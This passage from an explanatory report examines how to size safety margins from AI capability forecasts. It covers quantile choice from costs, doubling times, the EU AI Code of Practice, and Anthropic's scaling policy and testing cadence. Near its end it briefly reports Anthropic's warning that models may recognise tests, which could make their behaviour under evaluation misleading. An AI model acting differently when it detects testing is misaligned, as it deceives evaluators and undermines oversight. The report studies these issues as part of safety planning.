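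That miss is less clear-cut than it sounds because a setup error gave the models more initial access to the network than intended, as the researchers admit in a statement Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test was still hard, since an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. But nobody yet knows whether the Astra models would have solved the version AISI had in mind for its prediction.

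## How large should a safety margin based on forecasts be?

A planner who has corrected a forecast's upper bound still has to decide how much caution to add. That depends mostly on how much harm being caught unprepared would do and how long protections take to build, so no single margin suits every decision. A margin that looks generous can also run out quickly. The EU's code of practice for AI companies calls for a safety margin but doesn't specify its size, and Anthropic found that it couldn't reliably establish the numerical buffer in its own early policy.

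### Counting the same caution twice

Suppose the invented forecast, with a median of 40% and a 90th percentile of 60%, comes from a forecaster whose predictions are usually 15 points too low. The planner first moves the whole distribution up by 15 points. This corrects the forecast but doesn't add a safety margin, because the new median of 55% is the planner's best estimate. She then prepares for a high percentile of the corrected forecast, because being caught unprepared would be harmful. If she chooses the 95th percentile, she prepares for a score of 81%. Finally, she allows for dangers that the benchmark doesn't measure, such as what the system could do with tools that the test forbids.

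Past results justify the correction, costs justify the high percentile, and experiments with the system itself justify the last allowance. A planner who has already made the correction would count the same evidence twice if she then switched to the 99th percentile because forecasts are often too low. She would prepare for 91%, ten points higher, with no new evidence for the increase. She would make the same mistake if she applied the multiplier *k* from past misses and then widened the range again because of those misses.

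Adding up several cautious figures also overshoots. In the example, the 95th percentile is about 26 points above the median. Suppose there is also a one in twenty chance that the benchmark understates the relevant ability by more than 10 points. Adding the two gives a margin of 36 points, but both errors will rarely be large at once. If they are independent and follow bell curves centered on zero, their sum would exceed 36 points only about one time in 60. A margin that fails one time in 20 is much smaller:

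√(25.7² + 10²) ≈ 27.6 points

### Choosing a percentile from costs

Suppose each point by which the planner underestimates next year's record costs 19 times as much as each point by which she overestimates it. Let *q* be the chance that the record ends up below the score she prepares for. Preparing for one more point wastes one unit of cost if the record is lower and saves 19 units if it is higher. It is worth doing as long as

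19 × (1 − *q*) > *q*

The two sides are equal at *q* = 19/20, so she should prepare for the 95th percentile. In general, if underestimates are *R* times as bad as overestimates, the right quantile is *R*/(*R* + 1).

| Cost of underestimating, relative to overestimating | Percentile to prepare for | Score in the corrected example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 55% |
| 3 | 75th | 66% |
| 9 | 90th | 75% |
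| 19 | 95th | 81% |
| 99 | 99th | 91% |

The ratio is partly a value judgement. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. Very high ratios require percentiles that nobody can check, since a 99% bound needs 99 comparable past cases.

If the planner forgets to correct the forecast, her safety margin will be too small. The 95th percentile of the original forecast is 66%, but the record will exceed that about 25% of the time instead of 5%. She means to treat underestimates as 19 times as bad as overestimates, but her plan is the one she would choose if they were only three times as bad. Her expected loss is about 75% higher than it would be with the right distribution. If the original median was right and the standard deviation should have been 25 points, the record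 will exceed 66% about 15% of the time, and her plan would be right if underestimates were between five and six times as bad.

Choosing between a ratio of 9 and a ratio of 19 changes her plan by only six points, while the correction changes it by 15.

Many safety decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to start building a protection this year. Here *R* is how many times worse it is to not act when the danger arrives than to act when it doesn't. The planner should act if the chance of danger is above 1/(*R* + 1), which is 5% when *R* is 19. This version is better when harm doesn't grow in proportion to the error. For example, a disaster may be just as bad if the record passes the unsafe level by one point as by ten.

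### How long a margin lasts

If AI would become unsafe at a time horizon of eight hours and the best system now has one of two hours, there is a fourfold margin. It lasts for two doublings. More generally:

time = doubling time × log₂(margin)

METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but in January 2026 it estimated that they had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The table also includes a doubling time of four months, slightly shorter than AISI's February estimate for hacking tasks.

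| Margin | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 7 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 4× | 14 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 8× | 21 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 16× | 28 months | 16 months | 12 months |

Protections that take a year to build therefore need a margin of 3.3× at the slowest of these paces, 8× at the middle one and 17× at the fastest. If a planner chose 3.3× because she expected a seven-month doubling time, but the true figure was four months, her margin would last about seven months. A dangerous system could then exist for five months before the protections were ready.

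For benchmark scores, a planner can measure the margin in log-odds. If the record score is 40% and the unsafe level is 80%, the gap is 1.79 units. The record would reach the unsafe level in 21 months if it rose by one unit a year, and in less than 11 months if it rose twice as fast. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their capability scale became nearly twice as fast in 2024, so a planner should consider both cases.

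Measurement error alone can exceed a safety margin. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.5 times the central estimate of about 12 hours. If the unsafe level were 48 hours, four times that estimate, METR couldn't have ruled out that the model had already passed it.

### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. For each major risk, such as help with biological weapons, a company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. It must then include a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

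The code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no number. The margin must account for uncertainty about the source of the risk, for instance because capabilities may improve after the assessment. It must also allow for protections that fail and for weaknesses in the assessment itself. The code's examples of such weaknesses are tests that don't draw out a model's full ability and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

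That last phrase gives companies a reason to use the errors in their past forecasts when they set a margin. But it is only an example, and it refers to risk assessments. A company might not count its capability forecasts as part of those.

Companies must separately estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts. They must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties, but under this provision they don't have to compare earlier estimates with what happened. Adding that comparison would take little effort and would gradually build the record needed to correct forecasts.

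The code uses one margin to cover past inaccuracy, future progress and incomplete testing, so a company could easily count the same error twice. Companies must describe their margins in the reports they send to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The office could reasonably ask them to list each part of the margin separately.

The code requires companies to reassess their whole safety framework at least once a year, looking 12 months ahead. If time horizons double every 89 days, they grow 17-fold in a year. The code partly allows for such growth by requiring lighter tests between reassessments, for example at fixed dates or after a given amount of training. If a company can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, it must address that risk before going ahead.

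Regulators also need people who can judge these estimates. The experts who led the drafting of the code said that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development, and they wanted the office to set up a technical foresight unit. Their statement accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the code.

### What AI companies do

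Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure of the computing power used for training that accounts for how efficiently the company uses it. The buffer was meant to let Anthropic notice a dangerous capability developing before a model was scaled up enough to be dangerous.

This proved hard to put into practice. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It couldn't confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need numerical predictions later. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed possible sudden changes in capabilities with scale as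 a limitation of its assessment of misaligned AI. A buffer measured in effective compute gives little protection against such changes.

Even with smooth progress, a sixfold buffer may not last long. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a figure Anthropic's current policy uses as an illustration, the buffer lasts just under ten months. If the pace doubles, it lasts just under five.

A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model without stronger protections if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The July 2026 version describes its thresholds in words. One threshold covers systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet say in much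 detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The policy relies heavily on regular review. Anthropic promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it finds that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

When nobody can measure the distance to a threshold, doing some of the required safety work early is a sensible substitute for a numerical margin. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said the possibility was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

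OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie protections to levels of capability. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists versions of them from April and September 2025. Under OpenAI's original 2023 framework, for example, a model was high risk if it gave anyone with basic training, such as a first biology course, meaningfully better help in creating a biological threat. As with Anthropic's thresholds, someone has to judge what a test score implies about that help.

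In November 2026 Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In six weeks, time horizons grow by about 15% if they double every seven months and 39% if they double every 89 days, so the delay alone restores only a small part of a fourfold margin. But Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work, which could shorten the time it needs to build protections.

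### Scores and actual harm

An accurate forecast of a benchmark score can still be a poor guide to danger. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters predicted benchmark scores more accurately than they predicted OpenAI's risk ratings or company revenue. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark can exaggerate what a system can do in practice. The tasks in RE-Bench, which METR designed to track the automation of AI research, are tidy and give quick feedback. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once, so a high score on RE-Bench doesn't imply that AI can automate that research.

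Tests can also make a system look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought the omission was unlikely to have hidden much ability. But a related technique, majority voting, had greatly raised Minerva's score on MATH.

A wider forecast range shouldn't be treated as a complete safety margin, but planners still need a margin, because researchers can study the gap between test scores and real danger. They can give people a realistic task with and without AI help and measure the difference. If they find that tools reliably add 15 points to a score, the planner should add 15 points to her estimate and use the margin only for the remaining uncertainty. If nobody has studied the link between a score and the danger, calculating a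 percentile to the nearest point is false precision, and the score is most useful as a signal to start closer tests.

### Needless restrictions

Someone who prepares for the 95th percentile of a forecast will, 19 times out of 20, prepare for more progress than happens. How much this wastes depends on what they do to prepare.

In the corrected example, the record has about a 26% chance of reaching 65%. Suppose that level would be unsafe without protections. If leaving the protections unbuilt could do 19 times as much harm as building them needlessly, a 5% chance is enough to justify starting work. Holding back a useful product is more harmful. If missing the danger would do twice as much harm as a needless delay, the planner should delay the product only when the chance is above 33%. A 26% chance therefore justifies building the protections now but not yet delaying the product.

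The cost rule therefore favours taking cheap, reversible steps early and saving expensive ones for when the danger is more likely. The EU code allows for this through lighter tests and staged releases, in which a company gives vetted users access first. Anthropic's policy suggests it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding protections.

Fixed thresholds can become too broad even if nobody adds a margin. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Act's code of practice assumed that its safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold and consider others based on capability.

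Anthropic gives another reason to worry about too much caution. It argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do useful safety research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November that even six weeks was substantial, because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. The ratio should include this harm from preparing too much. But every company near the lead can use the same argument to justify going ahead, so an outside body should check how large the harm is.

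### Testing instead of forecasting

If forecasts are unreliable, a company could test its systems often and add protections when they come close to a dangerous level. This is often better, because a test result doesn't depend on anyone's guess about next year. But the company still needs a margin to cover the time until its next test and the time it takes to build protections. In the worst case, a system passes the warning level just after a test. The warning level therefore has to be below the unsafe level by a factor of

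2^((time between tests + time to build protections) / doubling time)

| Time between tests | Time to build protections | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.6× |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.8× | 2.8× | 4.1× |
| 6 months | 12 months | 5.9× | 23× | 71× |

A large error about the pace of progress matters a great deal if a company tests infrequently and is slow to build protections, but hardly matters if it tests monthly and its protections are nearly ready. A company can therefore depend less on forecasts by building protections in advance, so that it only has to switch them on.

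Frequent testing has drawbacks. Anthropic originally tested its models every three months, but once finished three days late because its staff were improving their methods. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. At an 89-day doubling time, six months of progress would use up a fourfold margin. Tests can also be too easy to measure the best systems, as METR and AISI have found. Anthropic also warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could make their behaviour in tests misleading.

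Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments would be too slow if AI advances very quickly. They want planners to follow several indicators continuously and to decide beforehand which results would make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing multi-week software projects on its own. Information from everyday use can also help. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed in July how such information could complement the tests companies run before release.

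### Decisions that still need a forecast

Before a company starts a large training run, it has to estimate what the model will be able to do, because attackers could steal the model or staff could start using it before anyone has tested it fully. Once the model is finished and its protections are ready to use, testing is usually enough to decide how to release it.

Protections that take a long time to develop raise the same problem. Anthropic plans ambitious research into defending its systems against the world's best-resourced attackers, and it can't put off this research until a test shows that such attackers would want those systems.

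A company that publishes a model for anyone to download also needs a forecast, because it can't take the model back. Other people may later find techniques that make the model much more capable than it was in the company's tests. The company should therefore consider a high percentile of its forecast for what the model might be able to do over several years.

Lawmakers have to look even further ahead. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. In two years, time horizons would grow about 11-fold at a seven-month doubling time, 64-fold at four months and nearly 300-fold at 89 days. No fixed margin could sensibly cover that range, so lawmakers need rules that change when measured capabilities change.

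Anthropic's own policy also depends on forecasts of competitors' progress. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If forecasters overestimate how quickly a rival will catch up, Anthropic may continue development when it had time to wait.

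Anthropic uses another forecast to help decide whether AI is dramatically speeding up its own development. It looks for progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The comparison with past progress protects against a false alarm when the expected rate is too low. But if the expected rate is too high, a real acceleration could look normal, so a cautious planner should use a low percentile for this forecast instead of a high one.
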